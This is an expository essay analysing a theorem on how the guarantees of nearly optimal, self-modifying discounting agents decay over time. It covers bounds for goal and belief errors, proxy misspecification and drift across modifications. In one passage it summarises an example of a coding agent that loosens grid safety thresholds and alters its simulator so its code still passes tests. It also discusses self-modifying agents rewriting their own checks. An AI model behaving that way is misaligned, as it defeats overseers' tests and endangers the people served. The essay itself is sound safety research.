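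Each of these times is the agent's *effective horizon*, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the number of steps that carry all but a given small share of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and a share of 1%, it is 459 steps. The agent in the chain behaves perfectly for exactly that long, because everything beyond the horizon is worth less to it than the error it tolerates. This is why Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" in workshop slides on their result.

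A builder could also work backwards from an acceptable loss at a given time. To guarantee with this theorem that an agent with γ = 0.99 loses no more than 10 points at step 1,000, the builder would need an ε of about 0.0004, which is demanding but imaginable. The same guarantee at step 10,000 would need an ε of about $2 \times 10^{-43}$, and no one could credibly show that a real system is that precise. Since the chain comes so close to the bound, a cleverer proof from the same assumptions couldn't relax these requirements by much. A builder who wants a useful guarantee over long periods has to assume something more about the agent.

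### The same effect in game theory

Game theorists already knew that an error can be small when discounted to the start of a game but large when it happens. In an *equilibrium*, no player can gain by switching to another strategy, and in an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by switching. In 1980 Radner defined a version of ε-equilibrium for games played over time, in which this limit must hold after every possible history, with gains still discounted to the start of the game.

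Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, showed that this definition permits large mistakes if they come late enough. In one of their examples, a single player chooses in each period between continuing the game, for a payoff of 0, and ending it, for a payoff of −1. Ending the game is always a mistake. But if the discount factor is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.01, the player can plan to end it in period 459, because a loss of 1 in that period, discounted to the start of the game, is less than 0.01. The periods start from 0, so this is the player's 460th choice, which is also where the chain of policies with an error of 1% fails.

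The same slack can also have good effects. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Each would gain 1 by betraying the other in the last round, and strict optimisers who reason backwards from that round betray each other in every round. But if the game lasts at least 460 rounds, with the same discount factor and tolerance, the gain from betraying in the last round is negligible when valued at the start, and the players can cooperate to the end.

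Mailath and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which judges a strategy at the moment when the player could depart from it. Under this test, for any tolerance below 1, the lone player must continue the game at every opportunity, and the two prisoners must always betray each other. In a finite game, the two tests give the same result for non-random strategies once ε is small enough, just as a small enough ε protects the waterworks for any fixed number of hours. In a game that can go on forever, they may never give the same result. However small ε is, ending the game in a distant enough period loses almost nothing when judged from the start, but a full point when judged at the time. Theorem 7 assumes only that the agent passes the weaker test once, at step 1.

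### Why the bound holds only on average

The bound in Theorem 7 holds only in expectation, and in a particular history the loss can be far larger than $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Tětek and colleagues show this with an agent whose first perception is either α, with probability ε(1 − γ), or β. The agent then chooses between two actions, a and b. After either perception, every later step scores 1 if the agent chose a and 0 if it chose b.

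The printed example seems to swap the two perceptions. In it, the agent hands over to a successor that chooses b after β, the common perception. Such an agent would almost always lose nearly everything, so it couldn't be an ε-optimiser. The example works if the successor chooses b after α, the rare perception.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, α has a probability of 1%. A failure that begins at step 2 loses γ/(1 − γ) = 99 points when discounted to step 1, so the agent's expected loss from naming this successor is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 points, which is within its tolerance. If α occurs, the successor chooses b and loses all 100 points that were attainable from step 2. The bound for that step is about 1.01, but it still holds because it applies to the average loss over both perceptions, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

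A smaller ε makes this failure less likely but no less severe. If ε is 0.01, α has a probability of one in 10,000, and when it occurs the agent still loses everything. This agent doesn't need hundreds of steps to reach a total loss, as the chain does. An ε-optimiser can accept a catastrophe because it is distant or because it is improbable, and the two discounts multiply. A one-in-ten chance of losing every point from step 231 onwards also lowers the expected value at step 1 by just under one point.

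A limit on the average loss also limits the probability of large losses. The loss relative to the best attainable value is never negative, so the probability that it reaches a given amount is at most the average divided by that amount. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the probability of losing 50 points or more is at most 2% at step 2 and at most 40% at step 300. By step 400, the permitted average exceeds 50, so the theorem allows a loss of that size in every case. These probabilities are based on the agent's beliefs, so they are only as accurate as its judgement of which perceptions are rare.

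### When the error is zero

If ε is 0, then $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ is 0 at every step. Tětek and colleagues use this to derive Corollary 15, which recovers Everitt and colleagues' result for perfect optimisers. The corollary's wording refers to ε-optimisers in general, but its proof sets ε to 0, and the chain is a counterexample for positive ε.

The proof replaces the original induction over time steps with two observations. Because π₁ is optimal, switching back to it at step t can't lower the expected value after any history. By Theorem 7, switching back can't raise the expected value on average either. The gain from switching back is therefore never negative and averages zero. This means that, *almost surely* (with probability 1), the gain is zero and π_t does exactly as well as π₁.

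An agent with a tiny error ε resembles a perfect one only for a limited time. The permitted loss at any fixed step shrinks towards zero as ε does, but for any fixed ε above zero, there is a step after which the agent may lose everything. A proof that perfect optimisers are safe therefore gives no assurance about the long-run behaviour of nearly perfect ones.

The two papers differ over the words "almost surely". Everitt and colleagues state their theorem for every sequence of perceptions. Tětek and colleagues reply that it is easy to find a counterexample to the theorem as worded, though they don't give one. An obvious candidate is a successor that fails only after a perception with probability zero, since a perfect optimiser loses nothing in expectation by choosing it.

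However, both papers assume that there are finitely many perceptions and that the agent gives each one a positive probability. Only finitely many sequences of perceptions can therefore precede step t, and each has a positive probability. If π_t and π₁ differed in value after one of these sequences, the exceptions would have a positive probability, which Corollary 15 rules out. So the two wordings agree at every step, and the candidate counterexample works only for an agent that considers some perceptions impossible.

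## Errors in goals, beliefs and patience

An agent that optimises perfectly can still do badly if its goal or its beliefs about the world are wrong. Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from such errors does not grow with time, even if the agent can modify itself. But the loss can be large from the start, and an error of one percentage point in the agent's probabilities can make it lose most of the attainable value.

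### Why the loss does not grow

The proofs for wrong goals and wrong beliefs use a short lemma. Suppose that the agent's estimate of a policy's value is off by at most d, for every policy and after every history. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, so

$$V_{\text{true}}(\text{best}) - d \;\le\; V_{\text{est}}(\text{best}) \;\le\; V_{\text{est}}(\text{chosen}) \;\le\; V_{\text{true}}(\text{chosen}) + d$$

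The chosen policy is therefore at most 2d worse than the best one. This argument works at step 1,000 as well as at step 1 if the policy in charge is still optimal for the same knowledge. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on perfect optimisers ensures that it is. The agent's goal may be slightly wrong, but the agent judges every successor by that goal, so it sees no gain in changing itself for the worse.

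The loss from an optimisation error has no such limit at later steps. With γ = 0.99, an imperfect optimiser that falls at most 2 points short at step 1 may lose all 100 points by step 391. If a perfect optimiser has the wrong utility function and loses at most 2 points at step 1 as a result, it is still within 2 points of the best at step 391.

In their slides, Tětek and colleagues describe agents with knowledge errors as having "performance constant in time". This is true of the guarantee, but the agent's actual results can get worse, because the loss at each step is measured relative to what is still attainable. If the agent wrecks the waterworks beyond repair at hour 7, nobody could get clean water from it afterwards, so the loss from then on is zero.

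### A slightly wrong utility function

A utility function has error ε if its score for a step never differs from the correct score by more than ε, whatever the history. The estimated value of any policy is then off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). By the lemma, the agent loses at most twice that:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 2 points out of 100. An agent can lose the full 2 points. Suppose one way of running the plant should score 1 and another 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. It has no reason to prefer the better one, and if it always chooses the worse one, it loses 0.02 at every step.

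### Slightly wrong beliefs

An agent's beliefs have *absolute error* ε if the probability they give to any set of next perceptions is always within ε of the correct one. The bound on the loss is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With the same γ and ε as before, the bound is about 99.5 points out of 100. Once ε exceeds about 0.0101, the bound is above 100 and rules nothing out.

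Belief errors cause larger losses because they compound within a single forecast. If the agent's probabilities are off by 1% at each step, its forecast and the truth share at least 99% of their probability after one step, but the guaranteed overlap after t steps is 0.99^t, which falls to half by step 69. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, independently derived the same limit while improving a standard result about agents that plan with imperfect models. The older result added the errors up, as though the model could misplace another 1% of its probability at every step forever. With the numbers used here, it allows the estimated value of a single policy to be off by 99 points. Lobel and Parr reduce this to 49.7 and prove that no smaller limit is possible. Doubling their limit, as in the lemma, gives 99.5.

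In the extreme case, the model includes a 1% chance per step of falling into a worthless state, a risk the agent does not actually face. This error has the same effect on the estimate as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.

It is unclear whether an agent could lose 99.5 points, but Tětek and colleagues construct one that loses about two thirds of the maximum. In terms of the waterworks, the agent chooses between two pumps at each step, and a single failure permanently ends the supply of clean water. One pump never fails, and the other fails 2% of the time. The agent believes both fail 1% of the time, so it is off by one percentage point about each and may always use the one that fails.

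The loss also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0.9, the belief bound is only about 1.7 points out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in general, when the model is wrong about what will happen, the limit on the value error grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). An error in the scores is less severe because the loss it causes grows only in proportion to the horizon.

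Tětek and colleagues also define a *relative error*, for which the ratio of the believed to the correct probability of each perception must lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. They state that their bound is tight for this error too, up to a factor of four, but their example does not fit the definition. It is like the safe pump, which the agent believes has about a 1% probability of failure when the true probability is zero, so the ratio is not finite. An agent with a relative error of at most 1% is much safer, because it cannot misjudge a small probability by a large factor, which is what ruins the agent with the pumps. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about distances between probability distributions, limits its loss to about 9 points when γ = 0.99.

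### Discounting too steeply

Suppose an impatient agent in charge of the waterworks has a discount factor γ of 0.9, when the correct value γ* is 0.99. It can run the plant flat out, which gives clean water for a little over six hours and then breaks the plant permanently, or repair it first, which means seven hours without clean water and then clean water for ever. At γ = 0.9 both plans are worth about 4.8 points, so the agent may choose to wreck the plant. At γ* = 0.99 wrecking the plant is worth 6 points and repairing it is worth 93.

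The difference of 87 points is the worst possible for these two discount factors. Theorem 13 of Tětek and colleagues gives it as

$$\frac{\gamma^{*k}+\gamma^{*(k-1)}-1}{1-\gamma^*} - \left(\frac{\gamma^*}{\gamma}\right)^{k-1}\frac{\gamma^k+\gamma^{k-1}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

where k is −1/log₂ γ rounded up, which is 7 here. This is roughly the number of steps that carry half of the impatient agent's discount weight. In the worst case, the agent gains everything it can in those steps and loses everything afterwards.

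The paper also prints a shorter approximation for γ close to 1, which seems to lack a minus sign. As printed, its exponent is 1/log₂ γ, and it gives a loss of 113.7 points in this example, more than the 100 available. For an agent with the correct discount factor it gives 3/(1 − γ*), although such an agent loses nothing. The version with the minus sign is

$$\frac{2\gamma^{*\,-1/\log_2\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$$

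It gives 87.2 and 0 in these two cases, which agrees with Theorem 13. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates a simpler bound from 2015 that puts the loss from impatience at no more than 90 points, so the corrected figure is plausible on independent grounds.

### Random errors

Errors in random directions do not cancel out, because the agent picks the option that looks best, and an option often looks best because of errors in its favour. Tětek and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the errors along the path the agent selects are, on the whole, at least as favourable as errors drawn at random.

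For errors in utility, suppose again that two actions have true scores of 1 and 0.98. The agent's estimate of each score is 0.01 too high or too low with equal probability, except that no estimate can exceed 1. In a quarter of cases it underrates the better action and overrates the worse one, so both score 0.99 and it may choose the worse one. It therefore loses up to 0.005 points per step on average, or 0.5 in total, which is a quarter of the worst-case loss.

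Random belief errors cause larger losses. Tětek and colleagues use an example like the one with the pumps, in which the bad option has a 1% chance of failing, and argue that the agent chooses it at least an eighth of the time. With γ = 0.99 and an absolute error of 0.01, the expected loss is about 11 points. Their figure for relative error works out to 5.8 points, but it comes from an example with the same flaw as before. Randomness therefore lowers the losses by a constant factor, but an agent with random belief errors can still lose a tenth of everything attainable.

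### All the errors together

Real agents will have several of these faults at once. Theorem 14 adds the bounds together, for an agent with optimisation error ε_o at step 1, utility error ε_u and belief error ε_ρ:

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon_o}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + \frac{2\varepsilon_u}{1-\gamma} + \left(\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_\rho)}\right) + f_{\text{disc}}(\gamma, \gamma^*)$$

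Here f_disc is the loss from impatience. Only the optimisation term contains the time step t. If ε_o is zero, the sum bounds the loss with probability 1; otherwise it bounds only the average loss. For an agent that cannot modify itself, Tětek and colleagues replace the growing optimisation term with ε_o, which is justified only if the agent's initial error bound still holds later.

Adjusting the discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 and a perfect optimiser has errors of 0.01 in both utility and beliefs. If it uses 0.99, the terms add up to 101.5, which guarantees nothing. If it uses 0.977, the utility and belief terms shrink to about 27 points and impatience adds 48, for a total of about 75. An agent with unreliable forecasts can therefore gain by giving less weight to the distant future.

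The true guarantee is a little weaker than 75 points, because the sum mixes losses discounted at 0.977 with a loss discounted at 0.99. A shortfall can be larger at 0.99, the correct discount factor, than at 0.977. Repeating the optimisation behind Theorem 13 to allow for this gives a limit of about 82 points.

Khetarpal and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a random world of ten states and two actions. When the agent had few samples from which to estimate its model, it did best with a low discount factor γ, and the best γ rose as the number of samples increased. Lowering γ has a drawback for an imperfect optimiser, because the optimisation term then grows faster.

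### Goals that are badly wrong in a few situations

The limit of 2 points for a utility error of 0.01 holds only if the error is that small in every possible situation. Developers can seldom check this, because at best they know that the agent's goal agrees with theirs in the cases they have tested. The successor that wants only good sensor readings gives foul water a score of 1 when the sensors show it as clean, but the correct score is 0. This makes ε equal to 1 by definition, however rare such situations are, and the bound is then 200 points on a 100-point scale.

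A *proxy*, a stand-in for the true goal, can be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. If a proxy copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, it is correct for three of the four settings, yet an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can still lead the agent to cause a crash.

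Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds. There is always a proxy that has its optimum at the worst possible state but stays within a set tolerance of the true values in all but a set share of sampled cases, however small developers make the tolerance and the share. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. They note that this proxy is not "particularly natural" and that their theorem gives no probability that training would produce one.

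How much harm a rare error does depends partly on its direction. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training generally does not push a system towards outputs whose proxy reward is below its initial average. Underrating an output this much is therefore usually harmless unless it was one of the best, whereas optimisation favours overrated outputs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes three small test worlds, each with six states and three actions, in which the proxy wrongly adds a bonus to only three of the 18 state-action combinations. The best policies for these proxies ranked between the 12th and 19th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the bonuses to produce poor results, so these worlds show that a few errors can be enough to cause such results, but not how often they do.

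*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how the size of the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are not rare enough, pushing the measure higher can make the true outcome worse. A limit on the average error is therefore a poor substitute for the uniform limit in the theorem.

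The same problem affects beliefs. If developers know a model's error only as an average over the data they collected, the bound in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* needs an extra term for the difference between the agent's behaviour and the behaviour that produced the data. This difference may be large for a strong optimiser.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond the existence of bad proxies and argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent for an energy grid has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers who foresaw this could forbid it, but the paper argues that a safe goal would have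 to cover far too many such possibilities. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which favours the paper's conclusion. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The paper acknowledges that most reward hacking in earlier studies, where systems exploited flaws in their objectives, was benign.

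On their account the danger comes from competence, and an agent with a flawed goal can do better under the right constraints than if it pursues that goal without limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a system that has five possible outputs and a proxy that overrates two rare, poor ones. As optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as the system concentrates on the overrated outputs. Perfect optimisation keeps knowledge errors from growing through self-modification, but it also makes an agent more likely to find the few situations in which its goal is badly wrong.

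## What the exponential result depends on

In the combined bound, only the term for optimisation error grows with time. It grows because the agent discounts the future and because Theorem 7 requires the agent to be nearly optimal only at step 1. Tětek and colleagues list ten assumptions and invite others to vary them, but there seems to be no direct reply to the theorem. Most objections therefore have to start from the paper's own definitions.

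### Discounting

The permitted loss grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. If ε stays the same while γ moves towards 1, the growth slows, and the permitted loss at any fixed step falls towards ε. Raising γ also has a drawback, shown in the last column of the table.

| γ | Maximum | Permitted loss at step 1,000 (ε = 1) | Constant loss per step that ε = 1 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
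| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

An agent that loses 0.01 at every step has an ε of 1 when γ is 0.99, but an ε of 100 when γ is 0.9999. If the horizon becomes a hundred times longer, the loss per step must therefore be a hundred times smaller to keep ε the same. If ε stays at 1% of the maximum, a longer horizon only delays the failure.

Tětek and colleagues agree that other ways of adding up future value would suit long-term goals better than discounting. But they reply that, apart from using a fixed end date, none is well developed or in use in open-ended AI algorithms. Their theorem is therefore about the discounting agents that people are likely to build, whatever those people care about.

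How worrying the theorem is depends on the reason for discounting. One reason is to make planning easier, but Tětek and colleagues also mention growing uncertainty about the future. Suppose the town has a 1% chance each hour of closing its waterworks for good, for unrelated reasons. The plant then has about a 1% chance of reaching hour 460, so if a successor failed from that hour onwards, the town would lose, on average, about one hour of clean water. In this case the discount factor describes a real risk, and the small loss at step 1 is the right measure of the harm.

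In their slides, Tětek and colleagues ask specifically for alternatives to exponential discounting. A different curve would change how fast the permitted loss grows, but the loss could still eventually become total. Suppose the weight of step t, counted from the start, is 1/t². By the same reasoning as in Theorem 7, the permitted loss at step t is then εt², which in the long run grows much more slowly than an exponential. But the steps from the 62nd onwards carry less than 1% of the total weight, so an agent with an error of 1% may still lose everything from then on. The same is true of any fixed weights with a finite total, because beyond some step the remaining weight is less than ε.

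Tětek and colleagues suggest studying a plain sum of scores up to a fixed end date, which does better. Every step has the same weight, so an agent that starts within ε of the best can never lose more than ε on average later. Mailath and colleagues note that their two tests of near-optimality coincide when players do not discount. But this agent can still save its errors for the end. If it runs the waterworks for 10,000 hours and may fall short by 100 points, it can stop work for the last 100 hours.

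### Near-optimal at the start or at every step

When Tětek and colleagues introduce the ε-optimiser informally, they describe an agent that stays within ε of the best in any situation it could get into. Their formal definition refers to one history at a time, and Theorem 7 applies it only to the empty history. Now suppose that the condition also holds later, so that the policy in charge at step t is an ε-optimiser for the history h that has actually come about. Then

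$$Q(h, \pi_t(h)) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi} Q(h, \pi(h)) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q(h, \pi_1(h)) - \varepsilon$$

The loss is at most ε at every step, so it no longer grows exponentially. This limit holds in every history, not just on average, so it also rules out the successor that fails after the rare perception α, because that successor is 100 points short of the best once α has occurred.

In their list of assumptions, Tětek and colleagues suggest that "value drift can happen even if the error is bounded at every step". If the error at a step means the shortfall of the agent then in charge, the inequality above rules this out. Theorem 7 allows growth because that shortfall may increase at each handover. Let $\delta_t$ be the expected shortfall at step t, compared with the best attainable, and let $\ell_t$ be the part of it that comes from the agent's own move in the world. The rest comes from the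 successor it names:

$$\delta_t = \ell_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1}$$

With γ = 0.99, an agent that has a shortfall of 1 and makes a perfect move hands over to a successor with a shortfall of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If that successor also moves perfectly, the next one has a shortfall of about 1.02. An agent can lose utility now to reduce the shortfall it passes on, or it can pass on a larger one. Requiring every successor to be a 1-optimiser when it takes over would forbid these larger shortfalls.

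The same difference in assumptions helps explain why knowledge errors look so much safer than optimisation errors. Mailath and colleagues prove that a non-random strategy whose payoff is within a small ε of the best at every point is exactly optimal in a game with nearly the same payoffs. For a single agent, this means a small optimisation error has the same effect as a small error in the utility function, as long as the optimisation error stays small after every history. A strategy that is near-optimal only when judged from the start need not be optimal in any such game.

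Tětek and colleagues limit the error in the utility function at every step and after every history, but they limit optimisation error only at step 1. They do not discuss limiting both errors only at step 1, in which case the loss from a wrong utility function also grows. For example, a utility function might be correct for 459 steps and then reverse every score, so that foul water counts as 1 and clean water as 0. At step 1, with γ = 0.99, it would misjudge the value of any plan by less than one point. A perfect optimiser using it would run the plant flawlessly for 459 hours and then lose everything, as the chain of policies does.

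### What self-modification adds

An agent can also reach the exponential bound without modifying itself. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, so a single policy can count the hours, run the plant properly until hour 459 and do nothing afterwards. It is a 1-optimiser at the start, and at every step it falls as far short of the best attainable value as the chain does. Theorem 7 does not capture this failure because it compares each later policy with the first, and here they are the same.

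This agent is a counterexample to the second part of Theorem 14, which covers agents that cannot modify themselves. According to the theorem, such an agent with an initial optimisation error of 1 and no knowledge errors should still be within 1 point of the best at step 460, but this one loses 100. The proof relies on the statement that for these agents "the optimization guarantee stays the same". This holds if they are ε-optimisers after every history, but it does not follow from near-optimality at the start. The ability to self-modify therefore makes no difference to the worst case when both kinds of agent meet the same condition. Neither kind deteriorates if it is ε-optimal after every history, but both may if they are only near-optimal at the start.

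There is a better case for treating them differently. Tětek and colleagues describe an optimiser in their slides as a *procedure* for choosing actions. Suppose the waterworks has a planner that searches every hour for a good plan for the whole future, then carries out only the first hour. Its search is imperfect, so each plan may be up to 0.01 points worse than the best one. With γ = 0.99, these hourly errors add up to at most 1 point from any hour onward, so the planner is a 1-optimiser at every step as long as it keeps running.

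(The tolerance per search has to be this small. A planner that accepted plans up to 1 point short could decide every hour to leave the plant idle for one more hour and then start work. Each such plan costs only one point, but the planner would never start.)

Now suppose the planner can choose successors. At hour 1 it considers a program that runs the plant perfectly through hour 917 and then shuts it down permanently. Seen from hour 1, the shutdown loses 0.0099 points, which is within the planner's tolerance. If the planner cannot hand over control, choosing this plan does no harm, because by hour 2 the loss from a shutdown at hour 918 has risen to just over 0.01 points and the planner has to find a different plan. It will go on doing so every hour. If it does hand over control, nobody reconsiders the plan, and the program shuts the plant down at hour 918, when the shutdown loses 100 points.

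Self-modification can therefore remove the procedure that would have renewed the guarantee, committing the agent to a flaw in its plan that would otherwise have been harmless. Other irreversible actions can also do this, but they usually destroy the opportunity itself. After a handover, the plant still works and any competent operator could produce clean water, so the whole loss is a gap between attainable and attained utility.

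Self-modification might also damage an agent's ability to learn from correction. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), which draws on work by Wang and colleagues, an agent that edits itself moves through a sequence of model families. General guarantees that it will learn hold only if the capacity of the models it can reach (roughly, the variety of patterns they can fit) stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise it may reach a state where a finite number of corrections no longer teaches it a general rule. An operator could then correct the modified agent's mistakes one at a time without making the next one less likely.

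Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew its own limitations would be more reluctant to modify itself, and warn that such knowledge may not help, because any deliberation about it is subject to the same error. The planner might know that handing over is risky and still value the risk at less than 0.01 points. A small penalty would change its decision. If its utility function deducted 0.02 points for every handover, no plan that began with one could come within 0.01 points of the best unless the new program brought a real gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfect optimiser needs no such penalty, but an imperfect one might. The penalty would also block any upgrade worth less than 0.01 points, and it would make the utility function depend on self-modifications, which would violate an assumption of Theorem 7.

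### Renewing the guarantee at each change

Near-optimality at every step is a reasonable requirement in theory. In the mathematics of gambling, *Renewal Plans and Persistent Optimality in Countably Additive Gambling* constructs plans that remain within ε of the best along every history by combining plans that are good at single periods. The planner works in much the same way. With a self-modifying agent, the difficulty is ensuring that someone or something keeps checking after the agent has changed.

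Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a scheme of this kind. A *harness* is the set of prompts, code and tools around a language model. In their model an agent rewrites its harness while the language model stays fixed, and it adopts a new version only if that version passes a test on sample tasks:

- The estimated gain on tasks that the current version fails has to reach a threshold.
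- The average change on tasks that the current version already handles has to stay below a second threshold.
- The first effect has to outweigh the second even after an allowance for errors in the estimates.

Each test has a small, known probability of letting through a change that brings no improvement. If these probabilities add up to at most 5% over the whole run, the final version has at least a 95% chance of being better than the first by at least the sum of the gains that the tests certified. For a run of 1,000 steps, this means a failure probability of about 0.005% per test. The steps don't need to be independent. Each adopted version becomes the baseline for the next test, so every test needs fresh data on the current version's performance.

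This result has no exponential term because the test is repeated at every change. But it assumes that the agent can't rewrite the test and that its performance on a given task stays the same over time. A freely self-modifying agent could violate either assumption. For example, a version that works well today but stops working at hour 918 would pass the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that can revise their own improvement process. Such a revision may invalidate earlier checks, so the checks and safeguards for later updates need reassessment too.

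Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which the first update succeeds but leaves the agent unable to generate any further change that meets the requirements. The guarantee still holds, since nothing has become worse, but it doesn't ensure that improvement will continue.

### The remaining assumptions

The exponential result assumes **unlimited self-modification**. Everitt and colleagues made this assumption too and called it an overestimate. It strengthened their result, because an agent that refuses every harmful change available to it will also refuse when fewer are available. In a theorem about what can go wrong, the same assumption makes failures easier to construct. Tětek and colleagues suspect that weaker forms of self-modification would lead to almost the same result, but the policy that counts the hours reaches the bound without any self-modification. For the planner, it matters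 which part of itself it can change, because if it could only make its search faster, it would still reconsider its plans every hour.

The exponential bound applies to agents that nobody corrects, because an operator who notices a failing successor and replaces it restores near-optimality. Tětek and colleagues leave out operators who could correct the agent's goals or behaviour, and see their result as an argument for more research on such correction.

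**An agent separate from its environment.** Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". They stand outside their environment, interact with it only in set ways, and have to be larger than it. Tětek and colleagues defend this assumption as a way to study one aspect of the problem until a better theory is available. Dropping it probably wouldn't help the agent. A hardware fault or someone else's edit could then change its policy without the agent choosing it, and a loss far in the future would still look small at the start. It would also be harder to establish that the agent is an ε-optimiser, since an agent smaller than its world can't work out everything its successors will do there.

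**Bounded errors.** In the model, ε is a strict limit on error, and the worst case assumes the most harmful errors within that limit. Tětek and colleagues suspect that many realistic models of imperfect choice would show a similar loss of value over time. They also expect the analysis to be very different if errors are random, with a negligible average but a substantial spread.

Random mistakes don't tend to fall just beyond the agent's horizon. If every handover carried the same small chance of permanent failure, the expected loss would at first grow roughly in proportion to the number of handovers. But the timing of mistakes in a real system may not be random. An agent that discounts the future has the least reason to be careful about distant events, and builders who choose successors by short tests can't see late failures. The chain of policies is an extreme case of the late errors that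 discounting encourages.

### Accumulating errors, value drift or an expired guarantee

The theorem supports a narrower claim than the one Tětek and colleagues make in their abstract, that self-modification may cause "gradual misalignment of a previously aligned agent".

The exponential result does not show that errors accumulate, since one distant failure and a single handover are enough to reach the bound. It also does not show value drift, since an agent whose policy never changes can lose just as much.

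The theorem proves that an assurance given only at the start does not last. This is a serious problem for self-modifying systems, because builders' tests apply to the version tested, and the agent may replace whatever made that version reliable. It also affects where builders should put their effort. With γ = 0.99, keeping the loss at step 10,000 to 10 points requires an impossibly small ε if the agent is near-optimal only at step 1, but an ε of 10 is enough if every agent in charge is near-optimal when it acts.

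## How errors add up over many modifications

The exponential bound that Tětek and colleagues proved comes from discounting, and a single distant failure can reach it. Many small errors can also build up over a series of modifications. How fast they do so depends mainly on what each modification does to the errors already present:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta$$

Here $e_t$ is the error after t modifications, for example the distance between the agent's current goals and its original ones. Each modification multiplies the old error by a and adds a new error δ. Starting from an initial error $e_0$, this gives

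$$e_t = a^t e_0 + \delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1})$$

- If a is below 1, each modification corrects part of the old error. The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − a), so the error settles at δ/(1 − a), the level at which each step removes as much as it adds.
- If a is exactly 1, old errors persist unchanged and the total grows linearly, by δ per step.
- If a is above 1, each modification amplifies the old errors and the total grows exponentially.

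The formula assumes that new errors all point the same way. If a is 1 and the new errors are independent with an average of zero, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so the typical (root-mean-square) total is √t × δ.

| What happens at each modification | Error after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New error of 0.01, a tenth of the old error corrected (a = 0.9) | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
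| New error of 0.01, a hundredth of the old error corrected (a = 0.99) | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| New error of 0.01, always in the same direction (a = 1) | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| New error of 0.01 in a random direction (a = 1), typical total | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| No new errors, initial error of 0.01 amplified by 5% (a = 1.05) | 0.016 | 1.3 | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ |

After 100 modifications, random errors and errors with 10% correction both add up to about 0.1. The random total keeps growing after that, while the corrected total has reached its limit. Weak correction is hard to notice early on, because with a = 0.99 the first ten steps look almost the same as with no correction.

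The protection that randomness gives is also easily lost. Suppose each error of 0.01 has a 55% chance of going one way and a 45% chance of going the other, so that the average error is 0.001. After 100 modifications, this bias contributes 0.1, as much as chance does. After 10,000, it contributes 10, while chance contributes only 1. If each modification also amplifies old errors by 5%, even unbiased random errors typically reach 4.1 after 100 modifications.

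### Drift in goals

Suppose each successor's utility function differs from its predecessor's by at most δ in every situation. After t handovers, the latest function differs from the original by at most tδ, because the differences can at worst add up. Drift therefore can't grow exponentially if each change is bounded.

Drift is exponential only if the steps get larger as the distance grows. This could happen at the waterworks if a successor that cares slightly less about clean water also takes less care over the goals of the next one. Even then the growth has to stop, because scores lie between 0 and 1. The amplified error in the table reaches 1 after 95 steps.

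The recursion applies to successors produced by an imperfect process, such as training. A perfect optimiser that could specify its successor exactly would have no reason to accept this drift.

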